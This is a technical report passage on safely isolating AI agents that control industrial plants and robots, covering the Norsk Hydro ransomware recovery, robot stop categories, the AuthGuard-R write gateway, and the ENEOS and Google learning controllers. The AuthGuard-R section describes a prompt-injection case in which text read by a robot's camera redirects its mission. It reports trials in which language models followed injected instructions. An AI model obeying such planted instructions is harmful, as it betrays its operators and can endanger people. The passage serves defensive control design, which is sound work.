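Production did not run directly on the group's IT platform, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an interview with Molland and Hydro's security chief, Torstein Gimnes Are. Most factories could therefore keep operating, much as a heater's local loop keeps working without the agent that supplies its setpoint. The attack did not reach the hydropower stations, which Norwegian regulations already required to be separate from the platform.

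The factories had lost their customer lists and order books, and could not run for long without them. Extrusion probably suffered first because its plants push hot aluminium through shaped dies to fill particular orders, while a smelter makes much the same metal from one hour to the next. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and staff use software to look up which one to take off the shelf. Without orders, technicians did not know what to make, even when their presses worked.

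Hydro's production recovered well before its computers did. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) reports that four of the five business areas were running at normal speed with manual workarounds. In early April, Hydro reported average output of around 90% in three of the four extrusion units, including the North American one, and around 75% in the fourth. BloombergQuint reports that Hydro's entire US business had four working PCs at about that time, three weeks after the attack.

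In its second-quarter presentation, Hydro (2019) estimated the cost at NOK 300–350 million for the first quarter and NOK 250–300 million for the second. Operations were largely back to normal by the end of the second quarter. The extrusion business bore roughly three quarters of the total cost, which Insurance Journal's *Cost of Norsk Hydro Cyber Attack Higher than Expected* (2019) converts to $63.5–75 million. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority later put documented losses at more than NOK 800 million, without a breakdown. By its third-quarter report, Hydro (2019) had recognised only NOK 33 million in insurance compensation. None of these figures separates the cost of the ransomware from the cost of cutting the network.

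### Paper, pensioners and missing buttons

Hydro's fallback took a lot of work and some luck. At Cressona, staff phoned customers and asked them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. Hammer set up old computers from storage to print the orders, bought printers and paper from a nearby shop, and had sales staff put on safety gear and carry the sheets to the plant floor. In Lichtervelde, Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the IT system had printed all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder, and his factory ran almost as usual. Elsewhere, employees searched wastepaper baskets for any printed customer data.

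Running the machines by hand was harder than finding the orders. Molland told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that Hydro had automated some equipment so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had experience operating it manually. Retired employees who had that experience came back to help. Hydro concluded that it had removed a few too many buttons and that it made sense to put some manual controls back. At Magnor, in Norway, the retirees helped print and sort orders instead, according to BloombergQuint. Magnor had also lost the software for its production line, and it restarted with a copy that a similar plant in Denmark sent on a flash drive.

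Isolating one agent would be a much smaller loss because email, order books and the other computers would still work. But Cressona's sales staff were free to carry paper because their own computers were down. If a plant loses only the agent that schedules its presses, its sales staff will be busy selling, so someone else will have to do the scheduling.

Hydro's staff also had days to improvise, because a late order costs money but usually hurts nobody. The hypothetical reactor in the previous section allowed between five and eleven minutes. Hydro's experience therefore supports a manual fallback for planning and scheduling, but it provides little evidence about replacing an agent that adjusts a cooling valve.

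People also can't take over if their controls run through the failed computer. Krebs recounts the 1999 rupture of a petrol pipeline (he calls it a gas pipeline) near Bellingham, Washington, which killed two children and an 18-year-old. Just before the accident, a computer failure had locked out the control room, and technicians could not relieve the pressure.

### The SANS warning against IT-style isolation

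In *OT and ICS Incident Response in the Era of Living-off-the-Land Attacks*, an article for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, Parsons argues against applying the usual office-network practice of cutting off and rebuilding everything to OT. He has no objection to rapid isolation in IT, but writes that the same actions in a plant can halt production, damage equipment or create unsafe conditions, because staff cannot take many control systems offline without affecting the process. If they understand a threat, have constrained it and see no active effect on the process, continuing to run may be safer than isolation or shutdown. He wants engineers to lead the response, and networks divided into segments so that staff can contain an intruder without an unsafe shutdown.

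Hydro isolated every plant within hours, following a script, and four of its five business areas were soon producing at normal speed. Despite its speed, this response is largely compatible with Parsons's advice, because Hydro mainly shut down the shared IT platform, where he accepts fast isolation. The factories kept going because their equipment did not run directly on that platform, a separation close to the segmentation he recommends. If the script had also cut controllers off from their sensors, the outcome could have been much worse. The stoppages in extrusion also fit his warning about lost production, although it is unclear how many of them the ransomware would have caused anyway.

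Parsons's argument is less useful for the decision Hydro faced. Gimnes Are told Briggs that when IT shut down the network, the company did not fully know what it was dealing with. The attackers also held administrators' credentials. Hydro could not claim to have understood or constrained the threat, and every hour of waiting put more servers at risk. Parsons gives no example of isolation itself causing physical harm, so that part of his warning rests on engineering reasoning, which is sound but doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

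The Hatch shutdown partly supports Parsons, since an IT engineer doing routine work upset a process he didn't know he could affect. It also supports isolation. Staff had found a risky connection and left it in place while they investigated. If they had removed it in a planned way before the update, the reboot could not have reset the control system.

If tests have already shown that the plant runs safely without the agent's outputs, a security analyst therefore has little reason to delay isolating the agent. If nobody has tested this, the analyst needs the control-room operator's agreement first, and getting it may take time that an attacker can use.

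### Finding the dependencies before isolating an agent

Technicians at Hatch knew that a link existed, but the engineer did not know what the software would send over it. A plant therefore needs, in addition to a network diagram, a list of everything that reads the agent's outputs, including controllers, databases, other software and people. Recorded network traffic and database queries are better evidence for this list than design drawings, which show only what engineers intended. The list also has to include indirect readers, such as a pump controller that uses an average another program calculates from the agent's forecasts.

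Staff then remove each output in a test and record what the equipment does. They can start on a simulator or an idle unit and move to the running process later, with the fallback controller in charge and an operator watching. The equipment may react differently depending on whether the output stops updating, goes blank, falls to zero, or changes suddenly when the agent restarts. At Hatch, a test that only unplugged the business computer could have passed, because the trouble came when the computer rebooted. An agent with 12 outputs that can each fail in these four ways needs 48 tests, plus some in which all the outputs fail at once, as they would in a real isolation.

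The entries below are invented, for an agent that runs a fired heater.

| Output | Reader | What the test does | What staff record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet temperature setpoint | Heater's temperature loop | Stops the updates | Loop changes to the operator's setpoint after 60 seconds, heater stays steady |
| Forecast of fuel use | Controller of the site's fuel-gas compressor | Resets the value to zero | Compressor slows, gas pressure falls at every burner on the site |
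| List of parts due for replacement | Purchasing software | Withholds the file | No effect for two weeks, then a spare pump seal is missing |

The second row is the kind of dependency that led to the Hatch shutdown. The plant should remove it, or give the compressor a safe default, before anyone relies on being able to isolate the agent. The third row resembles Hydro's order books, and a short test would miss it. The recorded result should also include what operators saw on their screens and how long they took to notice the change.

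Staff have to follow the effect beyond the first device and include it in the test record, because a valve can open as designed and still cause a reactor to trip. A record held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an earlier trip of the same Hatch reactor, which began when valves on the condensate pumps failed open. Such valves normally protect a pump from running with too little flow, so open is a sensible position for them. But this reduced the flow to the booster pumps downstream. Two of those tripped, a third started but could not supply enough water, both reactor feed pumps tripped, and then the reactor did.

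Testing carries risks and can miss hazards. According to the inspection findings, badly made test leads at Hatch 2 abruptly slowed a recirculation pump and reduced the reactor's power. A list of the systems that read the data would also have missed the cause of a 2006 shutdown at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which Krebs mentions. Heavy traffic on the control network there locked up the controllers of two pumps, whether or not those controllers needed the data.

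Test results also go out of date. As Krebs describes it, the update was meant to synchronise the two Hatch systems, so a test a week earlier might have found nothing wrong. A plant has to repeat the tests whenever someone changes the agent or any system that reads its outputs.

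## Stopping an industrial robot under AI control

An industrial robot arm can usually stop within a second or so, and stopping is usually the safest thing it can do. It is therefore an easier case than T2's reactor, which kept heating itself after its cooling failed. The difficulties come from what the arm is holding and whom it might be touching. Suppose staff isolate the AI agent directing an arm while the arm is using a vacuum gripper to swing a 40 kg metal casting from a conveyor to a machine tool.

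Once the agent is cut off, the robot's behavior depends on the kind of command the agent was sending. If the agent sends whole tasks, such as moving a casting to a fixture, the robot's own controller plans the path and drives the joints, so it can finish the move without the agent. If the agent sends a stream of target positions, holding the last value brings the arm to rest at that position. If the agent sends speeds, holding the last value keeps the arm moving, so a robot that accepts speed commands needs a watchdog timer.

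### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to when the machine cuts power to its actuators, which in an industrial robot are the joint motors.

In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts the power immediately. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint then brakes as fast as possible and the arm can leave its programmed path, so a casting it is carrying might hit a pillar it would otherwise have cleared by a few centimetres. With the power off, only the brakes stop the arm. A motor without a brake coasts, as Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains for the company's drives, and outside forces affect how it comes to rest. If a brake is worn, gravity could pull a raised arm down.

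In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along its path, and then the machine cuts the power. Universal Robots' arms cut it as soon as they stand still. ABB's IRC5 controller cuts it after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, ManualsLib's copy of ABB's manual. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on and the motors hold the arm in place. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 for stopping in a dangerous situation and accepts the other two. The likely reason is that an arm with power can move again if its software commands it to.

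The entries below for the gripper and the trapped person are inferences, and they depend on how engineers have wired the robot.

| | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | May leave its path | Stays on its path | Stays on its path |
| Brakes | Stop a moving arm | Hold an arm already at rest | Not needed while the motors hold the arm |
| Vacuum gripper | Needs its own supply, and the jolt may break its grip | Needs its own supply | Keeps its grip |
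| Trapped person | Arm locks and cannot back away | Arm locks and cannot back away | Arm can back away, but can also move the wrong way |

The gripper's suction comes from an electric pump or compressed air. If the stop circuit also cuts that supply, the suction leaks away and the casting falls. A non-return valve delays this but may not prevent it. Stopping the arm also strains the grip, because the casting pushes sideways and suction cups resist sideways forces largely by friction. If the arm slows at 5 m/s², the sideways force is 200 N, about half the casting's weight. Brakes that slow the arm three times as quickly triple that force.

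A category 0 or 1 stop makes things worse for a person caught between the arm and a fixture, because the brakes lock the arm in place. Releasing the brakes by hand could let the arm and the casting sag onto the person. Restoring power lets an operator drive the arm away, but it also lets the agent move the arm if the agent is still connected, so staff should isolate the agent first.

### How far the arm travels

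A formula in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, gives the stopping distance of a mobile warehouse robot, and it works equally well for the tool at the end of an arm:

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking starts, $a$ the deceleration and $d_{\text{margin}}$ a safety allowance. A tool moving at 2 m/s and slowing at 5 m/s² needs $2^2/(2 \times 5) = 0.4$ m to stop. If the robot takes 200 ms to detect that it has lost contact with the agent, the tool travels another $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ m before braking starts. The total stopping distance is 0.8 m, plus any margin.

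| Speed | Distance during 200 ms delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.025 m | 0.125 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.80 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.90 m | 1.50 m |

Below 2 m/s, the arm travels farther during the delay than during braking. A shorter watchdog time would help, but if it is too short, ordinary network interruptions will keep stopping the arm while it is carrying a casting. When staff isolate the agent on purpose, they can avoid the delay by sending the stop command to the robot as they cut the link. They can also slow the arm first, since going from 2 m/s to 1 m/s shortens the total stopping distance from 0.8 m to 0.3 m.

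The deceleration depends on the load. If the casting increases the mass that the motors have to slow by 50% and their force stays the same, the braking distance grows from 0.4 m to 0.6 m. The formula gives only the distance along the path, but the arm can leave its path during a category 0 stop, so it also needs free space to the sides.

### Keeping the emergency stop separate from the agent

If an emergency stop command had to pass through the agent, network latency and the model's response time would delay it. During a two-second delay, the tool would travel 4 m. A compromised agent could also ignore the command, and isolating the agent would cut the command's route to the robot. The emergency stop therefore has to work whether the agent is connected, disconnected or under an attacker's control.

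Conventional robots already have stop functions that can be used when an AI agent controls them. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a copy of ABB's safety manual, describes emergency and protective stops that use dedicated safety inputs or safety protocols. For example, a sensor that detects a person can connect directly to the robot's controller. A network designed to carry the stop signal may also be used, as long as the signal does not rely on the agent's connection. ABB lets the installer choose stop category 0 or 1 for these stops.

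Category 1 is usually the better choice when only the agent has failed, because the robot's controller can still control the arm as it stops. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. The case for category 0 is stronger if the agent could rewrite the robot's program, since the controller itself is then suspect. If nobody is in danger and the controller is sound, a gentler option is to have a fallback program in the controller lower the casting onto a stand before staff isolate the agent.

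### AuthGuard-R and its emergency actions

A write gateway can keep some bad movements from starting. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes one for robots that take their plans from a language model. The paper is concerned with actions that are physically safe but unauthorised. In its example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to nurse station 101 when its camera picks up a notice redirecting all packages to station 103. The model changes the plan, and an ordinary safety check may accept the new plan because the route involves no collision.

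With AuthGuard-R, an operator first approves a structured mission and signs it cryptographically. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits such as speed, and an expiry time. The model can only propose actions. Software converts each proposal to a fixed format and labels where its values came from, and an authorisation gate compares it with the signed mission. A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both accept:

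$$\text{Exec}(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) \wedge G_S(s, a)$$

$G_A$ is the authorisation decision and $G_S$ is the safety decision for an action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. The new destination fails at $G_A$ because text that the camera reads cannot change the mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested eleven unauthorised actions designed to satisfy the safety rules, and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone let all eleven unauthorised actions through. The two gates together blocked all eleven and allowed all seven legitimate ones. The researchers then ran 240 trials in which injected instructions tried to make a language model depart from its mission, for instance by picking up a different object. In half of the trials, a second model rewrote the injected instruction after seeing the first model's response.

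| Model | Injected instruction | Model followed it | Gate blocked the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed template | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by a second model | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed template | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten by a second model | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The gate blocked all 109 unauthorised actions, although the two models differed greatly in how often they produced them. This supports keeping authority outside the model. The trials tested the gate less thoroughly than the figure of 109 suggests, because the gate applies fixed rules and repeated attacks of one kind mostly test the same rule. The gate also enforces only what the mission contains. In an early run, it let a robot return to base because the mission omitted the condition that the battery must be low. After the researchers added that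 condition, the gate refused the same action.

AuthGuard-R refuses ordinary actions whenever authorisation fails, including when the mission has expired, the data on the robot's state is out of date or the checking software has an error. A delivery robot can usually just stand still after a refusal, but the arm in the example might be left holding its casting in the air. If the mission expired mid-swing, for instance, the gate would refuse the command to lower the casting.

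Chepuri and Srivastava therefore propose a small set of emergency actions that the operator approves in advance under a separate policy. Their examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. The policy would allow each action only in narrowly defined states. Those definitions need care, because releasing force could mean backing the arm away from a trapped person or switching off the suction and dropping the casting on them. A factory would also need to add an action for putting down the load.

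The researchers report no test of the emergency actions. Their other tests used symbolic descriptions of actions, with no simulator or physical robot, so the results do not show whether a factory arm would stop in time or keep hold of its load. They give no measured decision times, although they warn that rare long pauses can harm control. The gate accepted all seven legitimate actions, but seven are too few to show how often it would interrupt normal work. Even if they had been a random sample, the result would be statistically compatible with a refusal rate of up to about 35%. The security proofs assume that the gate is uncompromised, and they do not cover power failures or attacks that overwhelm it.

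### Standards and EU law

According to Schneider Electric's summary, ISO 13850 sets functional requirements and design principles for emergency stops. ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025, covers the safety of industrial robots. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* reports that in the United States, NFPA 79 also defines stops by category, and many machine builders go straight to the robot standard RIA 15.06. Engineers designing a particular robot installation need to consult the current standards, not only manufacturers' summaries of the stop categories.

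The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a 2006 directive, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. In January 2026, CECIMO asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to December 2027 in its *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026). The EU amended the regulation in July without including a postponement.

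Annex III of the regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires that losing or regaining power or a network connection not create a hazard. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop a piece it is holding, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once commanded to. If the agent's link counts as one of the machine's network connections, which seems the natural reading, the manufacturer must ensure that cutting it is safe. Annex III also lets circuits that hold parts stay on when the machine's other energy is off, provided the manufacturer takes special steps to protect operators. This exception could cover the arm's vacuum pump.

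The annex requires a normal stop to end with power to the actuators off. It also allows an operational stop with the power on, which resembles category 2, if the machine monitors that it stays stopped. An emergency stop must be available in every operating mode and must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must start or permit protective movements, which could include moving the arm away from a trapped person. Releasing the emergency stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. Stop controls must also halt connected equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous, such as a conveyor that keeps delivering castings to a stationary arm. The manufacturer's instructions must cover the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons".

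Annex III has further rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. An agent that learns while in use would probably fall under these rules. It is less clear whether they cover an agent built on a language model that does not change during use. The limit on the machine's task resembles AuthGuard-R's signed mission in that a collision check alone would not enforce it.

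Under the July amendments, also on EUR-Lex, the Commission must add rules for high-risk AI to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the EU's AI Act. According to a UK government memorandum reproduced by the Department for the Economy, AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine belongs to a class subject to third-party assessment and the AI either serves a safety function or could endanger health and safety if it failed. AI that only improves performance or automates work does not count, and the UK government expects few current machines to meet these conditions. Keeping the agent out of the robot's stopping functions makes the agent easier to isolate and may also mean fewer legal requirements for the manufacturer.

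## Learning controllers at ENEOS Materials and in Google's data centres

A robot arm can usually just stop, but a distillation column or a hall full of running servers needs continuous control. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker, and Google have both put learned software in charge of such equipment while keeping a conventional way to run it. Each controller chooses numbers for a fixed set of valves, setpoints or switches. Neither is a language model, and neither can write a program or use a new tool as an AI agent might. The comparison with an agent is close at the handover to conventional control, when the equipment stops receiving updated commands from the software, but much weaker for how the software might fail or be attacked beforehand.

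### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi that belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The column is heated by steam and by waste heat from other processes. The waste heat is cheaper, but it varies. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and changes in the weather could upset this balance. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa.

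Plant staff had already tried to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to supply setpoints to PID loops. They say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that neither worked. In 2020 Yokogawa proposed reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score highest on a measure its designers have chosen. The software learned on a simulator of the plant. This took about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president.

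Engineers then checked the controller against past and live data, and looked at how it would have acted when problems occurred. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The companies let it move the valves only after that.

The controller sets the valve openings directly. In the heater example's terms, it supplies the output $u$, not the setpoint $SP$, so the valves would stay where they were if it stopped sending output.

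Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that the product was good enough to ship. Operators making a round of adjustments every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 rounds in that time. The companies had required at least 30 days, and the run ended because of scheduled maintenance. ENEOS's Yoshiro Sakura says nobody had to take over manually. The trial is good evidence that the software could do the job, but it did not show how well the fallback works, because nobody needed it.

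ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after it had worked for most of another year in outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. That is 40% of the steam operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not of the plant's total energy use. Yokogawa also claims that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but its account of the project with plant staff describes a new version that started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns. If the model did change, the plant would have needed to test the handover again.

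At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Sakura said the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. Both this latest status report and the energy figure come from the companies themselves.

### What "normal operation" means for the column

At ENEOS, fixed rules limit what the controller can do, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop the controller. Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa and JSR also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned, but they did not describe these plans when they announced the trial.

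Plant staff say they can stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation if something goes wrong. But for these two valves, normal operation meant adjusting them by hand, so the fallback is an operator who has to be available, know where the valves are and remember how to balance them. The old 15-minute routine gives a rough idea of how long the column can go without an adjustment on an ordinary day, though a sudden change in the weather could shorten that time. After four years of automatic control, some operators may have little practice at manual control. Norsk Hydro had to bring back retired staff for this reason. Regular periods of manual operation would reduce the risk.

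One manager recalls that during the 35 days, operators phoned him several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, so their concern was probably unnecessary each time, and he says the operators are now comfortable with the controller. But an operator who asks permission first can lose several minutes when the concern is justified. A plant should settle in advance that operators may stop an agent without asking anyone.

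### Google's cooling system

Google's software at first only gave operators advice on cooling. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and in August 2018 the company announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that it did so at several data centres.

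*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's controller works. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards actions if its confidence in them is low or if they break limits set by the operators. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out. That local check acts as a write gateway, and it would still work if an attacker controlled the cloud software.

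Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to its conventional rules. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. Their other safety mechanisms include smooth transfer and constant communication between the cloud and the site. They do not define the neutral state or say how long the site waits after losing contact, and another plant would need both details to copy the design.

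Google's fallback is easier to rely on than the one at Yokkaichi because it's automatic. Conventional rules can run the cooling without the AI, so the main downside of isolating the AI should be higher energy use.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give more detail about a related system in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Google, its AI company DeepMind and the building-controls supplier Trane tested the system on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building. The paper describes its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The team modified each building's management system so that it could switch between its own rules and the agent.

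The agent sometimes sent no actions even though its connection worked. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and in some cycles these ruled out every possible action. Faulty sensor data also caused trouble, and the researchers sometimes discovered a data fault only after seeing that the agent had been "kicked out" of control. A plant therefore has to prepare for an agent that is running and connected but has stopped making decisions.

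### The energy results and the latest status

The oldest and best-known figure comes from Google (2016), which reported that the advisory system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test. For direct control, Gamble and Gao report that the energy needed for each unit of cooling improved by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. Google had deliberately kept the software within a narrow operating range, which limited the savings.

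Luo and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They alternated daily between the agent and Trane's rules for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the rules beforehand. These were commercial buildings, where demand changes more than in a data centre, so the results neither confirm nor refute Google's 30% figure.

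It isn't settled whether Google's data-centre controller counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source showing that it is. The label is plausible, though, because Luo and colleagues call their own system reinforcement learning and say they built on the data-centre work.

The controller's present status is also unclear, because Google has not recently confirmed that the 2018 system still runs, or at how many sites. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, but credits it with a 15% improvement in power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Google originally claimed a 15% cut in the overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. At a PUE of 1.10, that would bring the ratio down to 1.085, whereas 15% off the whole ratio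 would give an impossible 0.935. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 and does not mention AI control of cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

### From a missed heartbeat to the fallback

A heartbeat is a message that software sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. A watchdog timer at the plant restarts its countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives. In the invented example below, an agent controls a heater's temperature setpoint and sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds, and the watchdog counts down from 15 seconds.

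| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The last heartbeat arrives and the timer restarts |
| 3 s | The agent sends a new setpoint, which gets stuck in the network |
| 5 s and 10 s | Two heartbeats fail to arrive, and the heater keeps its current setpoint |
| 15 s | The timer runs out, and the write gateway closes the agent's session |
| 16 s | The DCS transfers the heater to the fallback controller |
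| 17 s | An alarm tells the operator that the agent is out, what has taken over and which setpoint it is using |
| 40 s | The delayed setpoint arrives, and the gateway refuses it because its session has closed |

The watchdog allows two missed heartbeats so that a brief network fault does not remove the agent. A longer wait would cause fewer needless handovers but use more of the process safety time, which also has to cover the transfer and the heater's response.

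The gateway can detect the late command if every command carries a session number. An expiry time would also work, provided the clocks at both ends agree. Expiry times are useful during a session too, because a slow model may base its answer on outdated readings. Luo and colleagues gave their agent one minute to make a decision from fresh readings.

The part of the software that makes the decisions should send the heartbeat, because a heartbeat from a separate program can continue after the model has frozen. A plant can also set a time limit on commands. With a five-minute cycle like Google's, that limit has to be longer than five minutes, but a heartbeat could reveal a broken connection within seconds.

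A watchdog does not detect a compromised agent that keeps sending heartbeats. Staff therefore need a way to close the session themselves, which would start the same sequence at the 15-second step. Removing the agent's cloud credentials is not a substitute, because the plant may not react until the heartbeats stop.

### How the DCS changes mode

The DCS typically records two modes for each loop. The target mode is the one an operator or engineer has requested, and the actual mode is the one in use. Both are remote cascade while a supervisory program is supplying setpoints.

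When the program misses its time limit and the loop sheds to automatic or manual, the actual mode changes but the target mode may not. A screen showing only the target mode would then still read "remote cascade", so the operator also needs to see the actual mode.

If engineers chose a normal return, the program should read the loop's current setpoint before it takes over again and start from that value. Otherwise it could send the value it calculated before the fault, and the heater's output would jump.

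A program that writes valve openings directly, as at Yokkaichi, needs a different fallback. Automatic mode helps only if a local loop can control the process. ENEOS had found that conventional control could not, so the likely fallback is manual mode, with an alarm to call an operator to the valves.

### Starting the fallback from the live process

Suppose the agent has been controlling the heater's fuel valve directly, and the valve is 62% open with the heater at 182 °C. An idle fallback controller has its own setpoint of 175 °C, so it calculates an error of −7 °C. If it keeps calculating while disconnected from the valve, its integral term accumulates that error, and its output may eventually fall to zero. If it then took over, it would shut the valve and could put out the burner.

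To prevent this, the idle controller has to track the live process. In each cycle it reads the actual valve position and adjusts its integral term $I$ to match:

$$I = u_{\text{actual}} - K_p\,e$$

The controller's output is $K_p e + I$, which then equals $u_{\text{actual}}$ whatever the error is. The valve stays at 62% at the moment of transfer, and the controller moves it gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

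The setpoint needs the same care. Suppose the fallback controller takes over with the setpoint at 182 °C and $K_p$ is 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree. If the setpoint then drops to 175 °C at once, the proportional term alone closes the valve by 14 percentage points. Lowering the setpoint gradually makes the valve close gradually too.

Tracking has a drawback when the agent is compromised, because the fallback controller starts from the last position the agent set. If an attacker has fully opened the fuel valve, a smooth transfer starts with it fully open. The fallback controller therefore needs its own limits on the valve and must be allowed to move it suddenly when the starting position is dangerous.

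### When a 14-minute ramp is too slow

The agent has left the setpoint at 182 °C and the fallback value is 175 °C. At 0.5 °C a minute, the ramp takes

$$\frac{182 - 175}{0.5} = 14 \text{ minutes}$$

The heater itself takes longer. Suppose its temperature follows the setpoint with a lag of 3 minutes, meaning that after a sudden change it covers about 63% of the distance in that time. During a ramp of $r$ degrees a minute, starting with the heater at 182 °C, the temperature after $t$ minutes is

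$$T(t) = 182 - r\left[t - 3\left(1 - e^{-t/3}\right)\right]$$

When the setpoint reaches 175 °C, the heater is still at about 176.5 °C. This lag does no harm if the setpoint was changed only because 175 °C is more economical.

Now suppose the feed has changed, and the heater's tubes can stand temperatures above 178 °C for only 8 more minutes.

| Ramp | Setpoint reaches 175 °C | Heater cools to 178 °C |
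|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C a minute | 14 min | 10.9 min |
| 1 °C a minute | 7 min | 6.7 min |
| 2 °C a minute | 3.5 min | 4.5 min |
| Immediate change | 0 min | 2.5 min |

The 0.5 °C ramp is almost 3 minutes too slow, although the setpoint passes 178 °C exactly on time. A ramp of 1 °C a minute works, with little margin. If the tubes could stand only 2 more minutes, even changing the setpoint immediately would be too late, and staff would have to cut the fuel directly or trip the heater.

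Engineers can prepare a slow ramp for ordinary handovers and a faster one for when the temperature is already near a limit. But the rapid cooling in the faster ramp strains the metal and disturbs the equipment downstream.

### Two stable controllers that become unstable together

If the agent's connection keeps failing and recovering, control of the heater may switch repeatedly between the agent and the fallback controller. This switching can make a disturbance grow even if each is stable on its own, meaning that it brings any disturbance back towards zero.

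An invented example shows how. Let $x$ be the error in the heater's temperature and $y$ the error in its pressure, both in scaled units, with time in minutes. Under the agent,

$$\dot{x} = -0.1x + y, \qquad \dot{y} = -10x - 0.1y$$

and under the fallback controller,

$$\dot{x} = -0.1x + 10y, \qquad \dot{y} = -x - 0.1y$$

If the temperature starts 1 unit off target and the pressure starts on target, half a minute under the agent's control brings the temperature back to target but leaves the pressure off by 3 units. If the agent stays in control, the pressure recovers during the next half minute and the temperature is off by 0.9 units in the other direction. The swings then slowly die out.

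If the fallback controller takes over when the pressure is off by 3 units, it corrects the pressure but pushes the temperature off by 9 units. The agent then regains control with a disturbance nine times the size of the original, and another minute of the same switching makes it about 80 times the size of the original. Each controller temporarily turns a small error in one quantity into a larger error in the other, and is switched out before it has reduced the larger error.

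A minimum time between switches, known as a dwell time, lets each controller finish its work. For both controllers here, the combined size of the two errors after $t$ minutes is at most $c\,e^{-\lambda t}$ times its starting size, where $c = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ allows for the temporary growth and $\lambda = 0.1$ is the rate of decay. The errors are sure to shrink between switches if

$$c\,e^{-\lambda t} < 1, \quad \text{so} \quad t > \frac{\ln c}{\lambda} \approx 11.5 \text{ minutes}$$

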